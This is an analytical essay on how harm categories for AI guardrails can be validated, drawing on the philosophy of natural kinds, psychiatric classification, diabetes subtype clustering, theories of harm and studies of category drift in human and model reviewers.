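The philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed this difference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Learning that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to expect other pieces to do so, but learning that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect the other men there to be third sons. Goodman called predicates projectible when they support inferences from examined cases to unexamined ones. On his account, whether a predicate is projectible depends largely on how often people have used it in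 predictions before. A category that a classifier has just proposed has no such history, so somebody has to start making predictions with it and see whether they come true.

The Reddit category for grief over lost AI companions is a small example. Someone who had seen the first surge of posts, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, could have predicted the second, when the company retired the model for good. Smaller surges coincided with changes at Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, which restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models the following spring. Rowe and colleagues matched the surges to these events afterwards, which is weaker evidence than a forecast. They also recommend that companies give notice and let users export their chats. If that reduced the distress, the case for the category would be much stronger.

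Richard Boyd, another philosopher, argued in the 1980s and 1990s that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, which is why these categories support predictions. Members of a species resemble one another because they share ancestors and breed with each other, even if no single trait appears in all of them. Romance scams fit this description. A stranger declares affection early, avoids video calls, and then claims to have a sudden emergency that only money can solve. A reviewer who sees the first two signs can reasonably expect the third, because the same plan for making money produces all three. It is hard to think of a mechanism that unites everything an annotator might call "Immoral/Unethical", so that label supports few predictions beyond the annotator's disapproval.

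Psychiatrists needed a practical version of these ideas because they had many diagnoses and few laboratory tests. In 1970, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze published a checklist of five kinds of evidence for a diagnosis. The right-hand column of the table adapts the checklist to harm categories.

| Robins and Guze's evidence | In psychiatry | For a proposed harm category |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | Symptoms, age at onset, circumstances | What typical conversations contain |
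| Laboratory studies | Chemical, physiological and psychological tests | Evidence beyond the text, such as payment records or an agent's action logs |
| Delimitation from other disorders | Criteria that exclude similar illnesses | Exclusions, tested on borderline cases |
| Follow-up study | Whether patients have a similar course | Whether the user returns, escalates or suffers injury |
| Family study | Whether the illness runs in families | Whether cases share a source, such as one script or one criminal group |

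Robins and Guze applied the checklist to schizophrenia. Symptoms alone could not settle whether patients with a good prognosis had a mild form of schizophrenia, as others had thought, or a different illness. Robins and Guze concluded that it was a different illness because these patients differed from the others in how their condition progressed and in the illnesses their relatives had.

For harm categories, follow-up is probably the hardest item to obtain, because a guardrail has access to the conversation but seldom to what the person did next. The checklist also has no rule for combining its results. A narrow definition may predict the later course best while a broader one fits the family pattern, and someone then has to decide which purpose matters more.

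### Five kinds of diabetes

Medicine offers an unusually complete test of categories proposed by an algorithm. Doctors divide most diabetes into type 1, in which the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin, and type 2, which covers 75% to 85% of patients and varies greatly. Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018), in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, looked for finer divisions among 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in southern Sweden.

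The diabetes analysis used six variables: age at diagnosis, body mass index (BMI), long-term blood sugar (HbA1c), an antibody that marks autoimmune diabetes, and estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance. Men and women were analyzed separately. One clustering method, which determined the number of groups from the data, found five groups for each sex. It put all patients with the antibody into one group. A second method, set to divide the remaining patients into four groups, gave similar results.

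| Cluster | Share of patients | Typical patient | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6.4% | Younger, has the antibody, makes little insulin | Needs insulin soonest |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 17.5% | Similar, but without the antibody | Most eye damage |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15.3% | High BMI, responds poorly to insulin | Most kidney disease |
| Mild obesity-related | 21.6% | High BMI, without marked insulin resistance | Fairly mild |
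| Mild age-related | 39.1% | Older | Mildest |

At first the clusters seemed to do well on every test. They stayed stable when Ahlqvist and colleagues resampled the data 2,000 times, and similar clusters appeared in three more groups of patients in Sweden and Finland. After adjustment for age and sex, patients in the insulin-resistant cluster developed moderately severe kidney disease at more than three times the rate of those in the age-related cluster. A gene variant linked to type 2 diabetes was more common than usual in three clusters but not in the insulin-resistant one. The clustering had used neither kidney disease nor genetic data, so these were real predictions. Ahlqvist and colleagues still declined to claim that the clusters had different causes or that their classification was the best one.

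The later evidence on recurrence is more mixed. Misra, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*, count 22 studies that found the four clusters without the antibody. But many replications assumed the answer, according to Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026), in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*. Some assigned new patients to the Swedish clusters, and others told the software to find four groups. One literature review that they cite covered 43 replication studies, of which only 18 left the number open, and just seven of those 18 found the original four. (Four of the 18 lacked the estimates of insulin production and resistance, so the count is a little harsh.)

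Studies of other populations found different clusters. *Clinical variable-based cluster analysis identifies novel subgroups with a distinct genetic signature* reports that, in 687 Asian patients, a vote among 26 statistical criteria favoured three clusters, which were also stable under resampling. Stability evidently can't determine how many categories there are. *Etiologies underlying subtypes of long-standing type 2 diabetes* reports the original four clusters plus a fifth in 348 Emirati patients, 57% of whom were in areas where clusters overlapped.

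Mori and colleagues describe a simulation in which a team led by Aoki generated virtual patients with no subgroups, keeping only the correlations between measurements, such as the tendency of people diagnosed younger to have higher blood sugar. The clustering software still produced the same four clusters. This shows that the same clusters can recur without any separate groups existing, provided that the same correlations recur. The result doesn't prove that the Swedish clusters are artefacts, because the correlations came from patients with long-standing diabetes and heart disease.

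Individual patients can also be hard to place. Mori and colleagues give the example of two women who are identical except that one has a BMI of 30.0 and the other 30.5. The formula puts the first in the age-related cluster and the second in the obesity-related one. Two doctors using the formula would agree on both women because they would do the same arithmetic, but their agreement wouldn't make the boundary more meaningful.

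The most damaging evidence comes from *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes* (Dennis, Shields and colleagues, 2019), which found similar clusters among 4,003 people in a drug trial. The clusters predicted how quickly blood sugar worsened, but age at diagnosis alone predicted it about as well, explaining 9% of the variation against 8% for the clusters.

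The gap was wider for treatment. Dennis and colleagues built a model from sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c, which clinics already record. It explained 35% of the variation in patients' response to metformin, the standard first drug, while the clusters explained 15%. They then used a second trial, which had assigned drugs at random, to compare patients who got a drug predicted to suit them with patients who didn't. The first group's HbA1c was 3.9 mmol/mol lower using the model's predictions and 1.8 mmol/mol lower using the clusters. Assigning patients to five clusters discards the differences within each cluster, and those differences helped predict how patients responded to treatment.

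Dennis and colleagues also found that kidney function at the start of the trial predicted kidney disease far better than the clusters did. This comparison is weaker evidence, because they defined the disease as kidney function falling below a fixed level, and people who start near that level are the most likely to fall below it. The trials had also excluded people with impaired kidneys, which may have hidden the main danger of the insulin-resistant cluster. Mori and colleagues describe a later trial that was designed to test whether the two severe clusters without the antibody respond differently to two newer drugs. The same drug lowered blood sugar more than the other in both clusters, but the trial lasted only six months and its patients had fairly mild disease.

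No official classification appears to have adopted the clusters. In July 2026 Mori and colleagues still described diabetes as currently divided into type 1 and type 2, and wrote that treatment guidelines typically handle everyone with type 2 in much the same way. One reason is probably that clinics don't routinely take the measurements needed to estimate insulin resistance. Slow revision is unlikely to be the reason, since a committee updates the American Diabetes Association's standards, including *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), every year.

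### Whether a useful category has to be a natural one

Defenders of the clusters can answer that a category may be useful without marking a boundary in nature. For example, Mori and colleagues point out that a person with an HbA1c of 6.5% has diabetes and an otherwise identical person at 6.4% does not. Little changes in the body between those two values, but doctors need a line to decide whom to treat. A single label is also easy to communicate and summarises several risks at once, whereas prediction models usually need a separate formula for each outcome. *Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2019 review, summarises the results of Dennis and colleagues but allows that recognising subcategories may still have benefits.

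The objection is stronger for harm categories, many of which are acknowledged conventions. Sangfor needs its gambling category because a bank doesn't want its chatbot giving betting advice. The category would be just as useful if poker players and lottery players had nothing else in common.

The objection is correct, but a category adopted for a purpose still needs evidence that it serves that purpose better than the alternatives. An operator could instead widen an existing category, use a continuous risk score, or leave the taxonomy alone. Dennis and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that the clusters performed worse than the alternative for choosing drugs. For gambling, the operator could compare how many betting tips reach customers with and without the new category, and how many innocent questions the classifier blocks in each case.

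Agreement and distinctness matter at least as much for a convention, because staff have to apply it consistently and users need to know what it forbids. Recurrence matters less, since an operator may reasonably prohibit something that has happened only once. But anyone who defends a category as a convention can't also argue that the data revealed it. For example, Sangfor can justify blocking betting advice by citing the bank's request, while a cluster of 50 similar conversations would explain only how staff noticed the subject.

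## When a category is a harm

The gambling conversations at Sangfor's bank could pass all four tests of a real category, but so could conversations about mortgages. The staff couldn't tell from the results which of the two groups to block.

The argument that detection can't ratify a harm category has four premises:

1. A classifier can show that some conversations form a pattern.
2. Calling the pattern harmful also takes a judgement about whose interests count and what wrongs the people who have them.
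3. Anyone who makes that judgement on behalf of others needs the authority to make it, as well as a good chance of being right.
4. Detecting a pattern supplies neither the judgement nor the authority.

If all four claims are true, a classifier does not ratify a new category by finding it. The claim about patterns is fairly safe as long as "can" means "sometimes", since software also finds groups that are only partly real. People who reject the argument usually deny either that harm requires a moral judgement or that the judgement requires authority.

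### Setbacks and wrongs

The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed an influential definition of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984), a book about what the criminal law may forbid. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, explains that the definition combines two ordinary senses of the word. In one, a person is harmed when something sets back their interests, meaning anything they have a stake in. In the other, to harm people is to wrong them, or treat them unjustly. Feinberg counts something as a harm only if it does both.

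Feinberg's example is a person so frail that a sneeze could knock them over. The fall would set back the person's interests, but the sneezer has done nothing wrong, so the government has no grounds to restrict sneezing. Feinberg also writes that nature or bad luck can block an interest but only people can "invade" one. An earthquake therefore does no harm in the usual legal sense, even though it does enormous harm in the everyday sense.

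Sangfor's definition of gambling facilitation looks less uniform by this standard. Helping a customer cheat at cards wrongs the other players by taking their money. Advising a willing adult on bet sizes may cost that adult a lot of money, but it is less clear that it wrongs anybody. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, places Feinberg among the philosophers who settle such cases with separate maxims, such as the old legal rule that a person who consents suffers no wrong. One could answer that a gambling addict's consent counts for little, or that the customer's children have interests too. Both answers may well be right, but they are judgements about whose interests count.

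The bank can ban betting advice anyway. Cohen points out that people may stop a speech in their own home that they would have no right to stop in the street. A bank has similar control over its own chatbot, so it can set rules without a theory of harm. But if the rule enters a taxonomy as a "harm category", other companies may copy it without knowing that it began as one bank's preference.

Some philosophers reject the moral half of Feinberg's definition. Under one alternative Tahzib lists, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Harm would then be a factual matter, and a well-informed model might estimate it better than a committee could.

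This definition of harm is too broad to settle what a guardrail should block. If a chatbot improves one person's job application, a rival who would otherwise have got the job is worse off, and so counts as harmed. Operators would still have to make a moral judgement about which of these harms to prevent.

The comparison also needs a baseline, and people can disagree about which one to use. Cohen imagines a woman drowning in a lake as a boat approaches and then turns away. This leaves her no worse off than she was before the boat arrived, but worse off than if she were standing safely on the shore, which some philosophers would treat as the normal baseline. An operator faces a similar choice of baseline when a chatbot declines to tell a frightened user what to do about an overdose.

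Other critics doubt that the word "harm" is worth keeping. Cohen quotes Ben Bradley, who calls the existing definitions a "mess" and wants to replace the concept. Joseph Raz argued that "harm" takes its specific meaning from the moral theory it is used in. Tahzib agrees and concludes that nearly all the explanation then comes from the theory, so people might do better to argue about the theories directly. Cohen replies that some cases, such as theft and stabbing, are clear, and that people can reason from these to harder ones.

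Cohen's method is more useful for staff reviewing a cluster, because they can ask how closely the cluster resembles a clear case. Tahzib's warning still applies to the definition they write, since putting "harmful" at the top gives no reason for blocking what it covers.

### Harmful dysfunction

Psychiatry has a similar problem, since a condition can be unusual or unpopular without being an illness. In the early 1990s Jerome Wakefield proposed that a mental disorder is a "harmful dysfunction", where a dysfunction is the failure of some internal mechanism to do what it evolved to do. *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach* quotes Wakefield's explanation that "dysfunction" is a scientific, factual term and "harmful" is a value term, which covers conditions judged negative by the standards of the person's culture.

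A disorder requires both harm and a failed mechanism. Ordinary grief hurts, but no mechanism has failed. A fault in the brain that makes reading difficult would do a person little harm in a society without writing. According to *What are Mental Disorders?*, even the amount of suffering that counts as excessive varies between cultures and periods.

Wakefield's division is useful for harm categories because it keeps evidence for the factual part from being mistaken for evidence for the evaluative part. Unlike a dysfunction, however, a cluster can form when nothing has gone wrong, so finding one establishes less.

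Judging harm by a culture's standards is also risky. Most Americans in 1970 disapproved of homosexuality, so it might have counted as a harm under Wakefield's test. In that case, only his requirement of a dysfunction could have kept it off the list of disorders. *The concept of disease in the time of COVID-19* reports Wakefield's view that the harmful-dysfunction account played a key role in blocking judgements that gay people were sick. The account may have strengthened the case later, but it appeared about two decades after American psychiatrists had dropped the diagnosis.

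Judgements of harm can easily look like facts. *Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* uses an explanation from the philosopher and psychiatrist Bill Fulford, that almost everyone thinks a broken leg is bad, so nobody notices that "bad" is a value. People notice the values in psychiatry because they disagree about emotion, desire and sexuality. Some guardrail categories are like the broken leg. Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that tells people to switch on a fan during a gas leak, so a category for such advice seems to need no moral premise.

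### Whose map

Ming and colleagues define Sangfor's category of "territorial-sovereignty misinformation" as a false claim about which country a territory belongs to, often hidden in a trivial question. Their harmful example presents Chongqing, a city in south-western China, as a South Korean municipality in a question about whether its hot pot restaurants have switched to Korean chili paste. Their harmless example describes an exhibition of Chinese mineral water at a lighthouse in South Africa, and names the correct country for each.

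No state disputes who governs Chongqing, so the example is false. Disputed territory is harder to judge. China and India both claim Arunachal Pradesh, which India governs, so whether a sentence placing it in India is true depends on which government's map is used. Ming and colleagues don't explain how their definition handles such cases. They place violations of territorial sovereignty under "Endangering national security", one of the ten headings that follow local content rules, so an operator in China would presumably use China's map.

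The guardrail also has only two verdicts, "black" for harmful and "white" for harmless. Fact-checkers can use less definite labels. The *resplit multi fact checking dataset* on Hugging Face, for example, labels an entry about Abyei, an area that both Sudan and South Sudan claim, as "insufficient-contradictory". With only two labels, someone has to choose a side on such claims or leave them out of the category.

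Territorial claims and gambling went through the same pipeline, and the guardrail's F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.99 on territorial claims and from 0.52 to 0.99 on gambling. If an Indian company reversed the labels on every sentence about Arunachal Pradesh, a guardrail could probably learn those labels just as well and score just as high.

Guardrails from other developers scored between 0 and 0.27 on the territorial test. Ming and colleagues call such results "real blind spots". That is plausible for Alibaba's models, since Alibaba also has to follow Chinese content rules, but less convincing for Meta's and Google's. Those models score low partly because they handle Chinese poorly, but their developers may also never have meant to block a silly question about hot pot, in which case allowing it isn't a failure.

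Feinberg's definition doesn't easily cover the hot pot question either. The person asking has a false belief, and a chatbot that plays along may reinforce it, but it is hard to name anyone whose interests suffer much. Sangfor's customers have a better reason to block the question, because they have to obey the law where they operate. That justifies a legal-compliance category in one country, but a company elsewhere would need a different reason to adopt it.

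In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) present a small guard model for Russian and English. They write that its taxonomy encodes one deployment policy and is not a claim about harm in general. They describe several categories, including politics and religion, as normative, and what counts as unsafe within them as a product decision. They advise operators with a different policy to relabel the data and retrain the model.

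The model's policy is built into the template that formats each conversation, and the template silently drops any system instructions an operator adds. An operator can edit the template but then has to validate the model again, and few are likely to go to that trouble. The built-in policy lists "false authority info" and "military disinfo" under "Politics", so anyone who uses the default also accepts someone else's view of which statements about the authorities and the army are false.

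Only about a fifth of the 192,464 unsafe training examples have a category. The rest are only marked unsafe, and the labels come from earlier datasets with their own conventions. Oblakov and colleagues also leave one policy category out of their report, although it has 2,948 training examples and appears in the published template. The model returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so a blocked user can't tell whether that category was the reason.

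Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that what companies present as objective risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address. Some of those choices can still be better than others. A policy against tips that cause gas explosions is easier to defend than one about the army's reputation, but the defence has to refer to the people who might be hurt.

### The vote on homosexuality

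A well-documented dispute over whether a recognised category counted as a harm took place in American psychiatry. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists the conditions that psychiatrists diagnose. The first edition, in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". Psychiatrists on both sides agreed on which people the label described but disagreed about whether those people were ill.

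Some of the dispute was factual. Many psychiatrists believed that homosexuality was rare and that gay men were severely disturbed, but they had mostly studied patients. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) describes how researchers outside psychiatry undermined both beliefs. Alfred Kinsey surveyed thousands of people and found that homosexuality was much more common than psychiatrists thought, though later estimates are lower than his. Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist, compared the test results of 30 gay men with those of 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay group.

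Psychiatrists mostly ignored this research until gay activists disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The organisers then gave activists places on panels. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer, disguised as "Dr. H Anonymous", spoke about the discrimination gay psychiatrists faced in their profession.

The research alone couldn't settle the question because the manual had no agreed definition of a disorder. Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist working on the diagnosis, proposed that a disorder regularly causes distress or a general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people had neither. Opponents held that heterosexuality was the best way to function and that anything else fell short. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* (Zachar and Kendler, 2012) recounts Spitzer's reply that if falling short were enough for a diagnosis, psychiatrists should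 also diagnose racism, religious fanaticism and male chauvinism.

In December 1973 the association's Board of Trustees voted 13 to 0, with two abstentions, to remove the diagnosis, according to Psychiatric News' *Trailblazing Psychiatrist Leaves Legacy of Social Caring*. Accounts of the earlier steps conflict. Drescher writes that the committee responsible for the manual's categories accepted Spitzer's reasoning, which several other committees then reviewed. Zachar and Kendler write that Spitzer expected to lose in that committee, bypassed it, and won the support of three others.

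Opponents, many of them psychoanalysts, collected 234 signatures and forced a referendum of the members. APA Foundation's *APA Official Ballot for Amendments Referendum* records 5,854 votes for the Board, 3,810 against and 367 abstentions. Support was 61%, or the usually cited 58% if abstentions are included. Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, reports 17,910 eligible members, which makes the turnout 56%, though the losing side later claimed that only a quarter had voted.

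Kihss also reports a more serious complaint, from eight psychiatrists who asked for another vote. Before the ballot, members had received a letter signed by the association's leaders, urging them to support the Board. The National Gay Task Force, a gay-rights group, had conceived and paid for the letter, and the psychiatrists argued that this had improperly influenced the result.

Critics have said ever since that science can't be decided by a vote. Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* notes that the referendum gave psychiatry's opponents an argument for decades. Drescher replies that the people who wanted to keep the diagnosis asked for the vote, and that members voted on whether to uphold the Board's decision, not directly on the diagnosis. The second reply is rather weak, since a vote against the Board would have restored the diagnosis.

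Zachar and Kendler defend voting more generally. Scientists already use something like it when they review grants and papers, and it has a place when the evidence doesn't compel an answer and a decision can't wait. They compare the dispute in psychiatry to the one over astronomers' 2006 vote that Pluto was not a planet. In both disputes, they argue, the losers objected less to voting than to which community had the authority to decide. In psychiatry, psychoanalysts who relied on clinical experience lost to researchers who relied on studies. Zachar and Kendler would give such decisions to well-informed experts, chosen by a process that the wider profession considers fair.

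The comparison with Pluto also shows why authority matters more in psychiatry. Reclassifying Pluto does not affect it, but being gay is a different experience in a society that calls it an illness. The association's decision affected millions of people who had no vote, and many gay psychiatrists who could vote were afraid to identify themselves.

Despite the majority in the referendum, many association members probably still thought the diagnosis was medically right and had either accepted the Board's authority to remove it or not voted. About four years after the vote, Time's *Sexes* reported a journal's survey of 10,000 members. Of the first 2,500 to answer, 69% said that homosexuality was usually a "pathological adaptation". People with strong views may have answered first, so the true figure could have been lower.

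The decision was also a compromise. The association added a new diagnosis to the manual, "Sexual Orientation Disturbance", for people distressed by their attraction to the same sex, and later replaced it with a similar one. Critics asked whether short people unhappy about their height were mentally ill too. The association removed the last of these diagnoses in 1987.

### A harm without a name

Psychiatrists had a category for something that was not an illness, but people can also make the opposite error and have no category for something that harms them. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses the best-known example in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawing on a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller.

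Carmita Wood worked for eight years in a physics department at Cornell University, where a senior professor repeatedly groped her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. She developed pains from the stress and resigned after she asked for a transfer and didn't get one. On her application for unemployment benefit, she wrote that she had left for personal reasons, and the officials rejected her claim.

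Wood took her story to Lin Farley, who taught a course at Cornell on women and work. Other women there had similar stories, and in 1975 a group of them planned a public meeting about the problem. They needed a term for the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but these seemed too narrow for behaviour that ranged from persistent remarks to assault, so they chose "sexual harassment".

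Fricker calls what happened to Wood before that meeting a hermeneutical injustice. People make sense of their lives with concepts they share with others, and women had little part in the professions that shaped those concepts, such as law, journalism and academic research. The professor also lacked the concept of sexual harassment, but its absence suited him and left Wood unable to explain herself. Fricker distinguishes this from bad luck, such as that of a patient whose disease doctors haven't yet discovered. The patient also suffers from a gap in shared understanding, but the gap doesn't result from unequal power.

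The philosopher Rebecca Mason objects that Fricker makes the women sound more confused than they were. They knew the men were mistreating them and could discuss it as soon as they met. On Mason's reading, mainly the employers and officials lacked understanding. Her objection seems fair, although even women who understood their own experience couldn't use a category that the benefits office didn't recognise.

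Software that sorted resignation forms in 1974 would have put Wood's under "personal reasons". A better system with full accounts from many women might have found the pattern, and that would have helped. But few women had written down what happened to them, because they had no reason to think anyone would treat it as a complaint. Judges could read full accounts and still see no legal wrong. In 1975 a federal court in Arizona dismissed a case brought by two women against their employer and described their supervisor's advances as a "personal proclivity". The Supreme Court accepted in 1986 that a hostile working environment could be sex discrimination.

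This case complicates the premise about authority. The women in Ithaca recognised the harm without having any authority, while the officials who had the authority to decide Wood's claim wrongly rejected it. Authority is therefore no guide to whether something is a harm, and people without it may be the first to recognise one. But the women couldn't force employers to stop on their own, and it took the courts and regulators another decade to do so.

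### Predicting a verdict and giving it

The hardest objection to answer is that even if harm involves moral judgement, models can predict moral judgements. Guard models learn from human labels, and the people who label the data often disagree. Oblakov and colleagues cite chance-corrected agreement of 0.55 to 0.72 among the annotators of one safety dataset. A good model might match the majority's view more often than a typical annotator does. It could even predict what people would decide after hearing both sides. If its predictions were nearly always right, convening a committee would seem to only delay the decision.

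One weakness of this proposal is that a model learns from judgements people have already made. A model trained on psychiatrists' notes in 1972 would have learned to diagnose homosexuality as a disorder, and would have scored well when tested against psychiatrists' judgements. A model trained on employers' decisions would have learned to ignore Wood. Past labels are least reliable for new categories, because the labels are either missing or themselves in dispute.

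Only a decision changes what other people may do, however accurately someone forecasts it. A lawyer who always predicts the judge's ruling still can't send anyone to prison. A defender could argue that a sufficiently good model would foresee the change, and perhaps someone who had read Hooker's study and followed the protests could have forecast the Board's vote exactly. The diagnosis would still have stayed in the manual until the Board acted.

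Who adopts a new category matters to the people it affects. If a company closes someone's account under the category, that person can ask who adopted it, dispute the reasons, and try to get the decision reversed. But if the company answers only that its model predicts most people would approve, there is nobody to persuade. The predictions could also become impossible to check against human judgment. If companies stop asking people and train each new model on the previous one's verdicts, high agreement will show only that the models agree with one another.

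The reply has limits, because people with authority can delegate it. A company could let a model approve new subcategories of fraud without human review. The model's accuracy would be an excellent reason to do so, and the company would remain answerable for the results. An engineer who discovers a new method of poisoning in the chatbot's traffic also shouldn't wait for a committee before blocking it. But the block doesn't settle whether the category should stay, how far it should extend, or whether a toxicologist who asks the same question should lose their account.

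## How categories change meaning, and how the change is detected

Suppose a company adopts a harassment category in January. Its reviewers flag insults aimed at a particular person and ignore general rudeness. By December they also flag sarcasm, although nobody has edited the definition, and users are losing their accounts over remarks the company allowed in January. This is taxonomy drift, a change in what a category covers in practice that no recorded decision explains. The company has in effect prohibited sarcasm without anybody ratifying the change.

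Drift often shows up as a change in a count, but counts also change for other reasons. The company may have gained users, or its existing users may be harassing each other more. The company may also have announced a wider definition, which affects users in the same way as drift but leaves a record they can read and dispute.

| What changed | Harassment flags | Old conversations, labelled again |
|---|---|---|
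| The company gained users | Rise | Same labels |
| Users harass each other more | Rise | Same labels |
| The company announced a wider definition | Rise from a known date | More flags, with a record to explain them |
| Reviewers began to flag sarcasm | Rise, often slowly | More flags, with no record to explain them |

Drift can also narrow a category or move cases between neighbouring ones. If reviewers start filing romance scams under "manipulation" instead of "fraud", the total number of flags stays the same, but the fraud count falls and the scammers may face a different penalty.

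### When threats become rare

People sometimes widen a category because examples of it have become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots each, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For half the students, 50% of the dots came from the bluer half of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps after the 200th dot and stayed at 6% from the 351st. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue, while the first group's answers hardly changed.

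The effect appeared even when Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become less common, and even when the drop was sudden. In another experiment, they asked some students to answer consistently and offered part of that group a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The bonus reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it, and the instruction alone didn't help. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

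Two further experiments used judgements closer to content review. In one, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces fell from half of the total to 6%, the students began to judge more of the neutral faces to be threatening. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

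A company that drives out violent threats could run into the same problem. Its reviewers would see mostly mild messages, start to flag obvious exaggeration, and report that threats were as common as ever. Gilbert told Medical Xpress (2018) that knowing about the effect doesn't prevent it, so institutions may need mechanisms to guard against it, but that nobody yet knew what would work.

These experiments don't show how large the effect is in a moderation team. The participants were students at one university, and their answers had no consequences. Reviewers usually have written rules, and some have supervisors who check their work. The effect can also go the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, most studies find that rarity makes people miss more targets and become less willing to call an ambiguous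 item a target. Scanning long conversations for a passing mention of suicide may be closer to visual search than to sorting dots. So a company can't predict the direction of the drift just from knowing that a harm has become rare.

### Concept creep

In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam described a slower widening, which he called "concept creep". He argued that the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had all broadened in recent decades. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, explain his two directions of change using the example of bullying. In the 1970s, the word meant intentional and repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It crept "vertically" when people applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight, and "horizontally" when they applied it to different behaviour, such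 as shunning a colleague at work or sending abuse online.

The distinction is useful for harm categories because the two directions of change need different checks. If a reviewer starts flagging sarcasm as harassment, the threshold has dropped, and an operator could detect this by looking at borderline cases. Counting it as harassment to share someone's address without their consent adds a new subject to the category, and these cases may not resemble any earlier ones.

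Haslam's critics disagree about the widening. Some psychologists value it because it lets people recognise mistreatment that others used to overlook, while some worry that it turns ordinary unhappiness into illness and trivialises severe cases. The evidence for creep also varies between concepts. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction on "anxiety" and "depression" in several decades of psychology abstracts and general American texts. The words near them had become more severe on average, which is the opposite of what vertical creep predicts.

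Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has expanded in AI. They start from the definition in safety engineering, where a safe system has no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. In AI, the term has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to users' moods and emotional wellbeing. They attribute this partly to the technology, since a chatbot can affect someone's state of mind in ways a nuclear power station's control system can't.

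Their history is a convincing account of how the word's use has broadened, but not a clean example of drift. They compare engineers' usage with that of governments, AI companies and think tanks, so some of the difference may come from separate groups using the same word differently. Some of the broadening was also deliberate and public. For example, the discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit lists societal harms, including bias and disruption to jobs, alongside misuse and loss of control. To show that a classifier's category has drifted, an operator has to compare the same category in the same system at two dates and check that nobody decided to change it.

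### Rules that change as people apply them

People also revise a standard because of what they learn from the cases. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use a tool that turned their grades of a language model's outputs into automatic checks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. They added criteria when they met new kinds of error and reinterpreted existing ones, which Shankar and colleagues called "criteria drift". The study was small and its models are long out of date, but the finding is about people, so better models don't make it obsolete.

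A reviewer who has read 40 romance scams probably understands them better than one who has read two. As a result, the reviewer's first few labels and last few follow different rules, and a classifier trained on all of them learns a mixture of those rules.

Much of what reviewers learn never reaches the written definition. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a set of written category definitions for sorting politicians' statements about EU summits by whether they claim credit, share it or blame someone else. The original coders, who had trained together and refined the rules over several rounds, agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. If a company's reviewers left and their replacements had only the written definitions, the categories could change in meaning within a week, even if nobody edited the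 text.

### How a model's verdicts shift

A classifier with fixed weights and instructions that reads one conversation at a time has no memory of earlier cases, so it can't widen a category in response to examples becoming rare. But companies retrain classifiers, put many items into one prompt to save money, replace models, and tidy up the wording of their rules, and any of these changes can move a category's boundary.

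Retraining may narrow a category that has become rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one of two categories became much less common. On a test where that category made up 161 of 999 items, the network found only 61% of its members, though 99% of the items it assigned to the category were correct. Human participants in the dot experiment had made the opposite error. The network was tiny, so the result is limited as direct evidence about large language models. But the likely cause, that a model rewarded for overall accuracy can do well by favouring the common answer, applies widely. Sangfor's practice of making half of its synthetic training conversations harmful should help prevent this narrowing.

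When a prompt contains many items, a model's verdict on one can depend on the others. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five fairly small open models rate the harm in 2,000 social-media comments, in random batches of 25. Shuffling the comments into new batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions, compared with 4% to 7% for trivial changes such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions across this task and the grading of students' answers. Both the neighbouring comments and the model's own earlier verdicts contributed to the changes.

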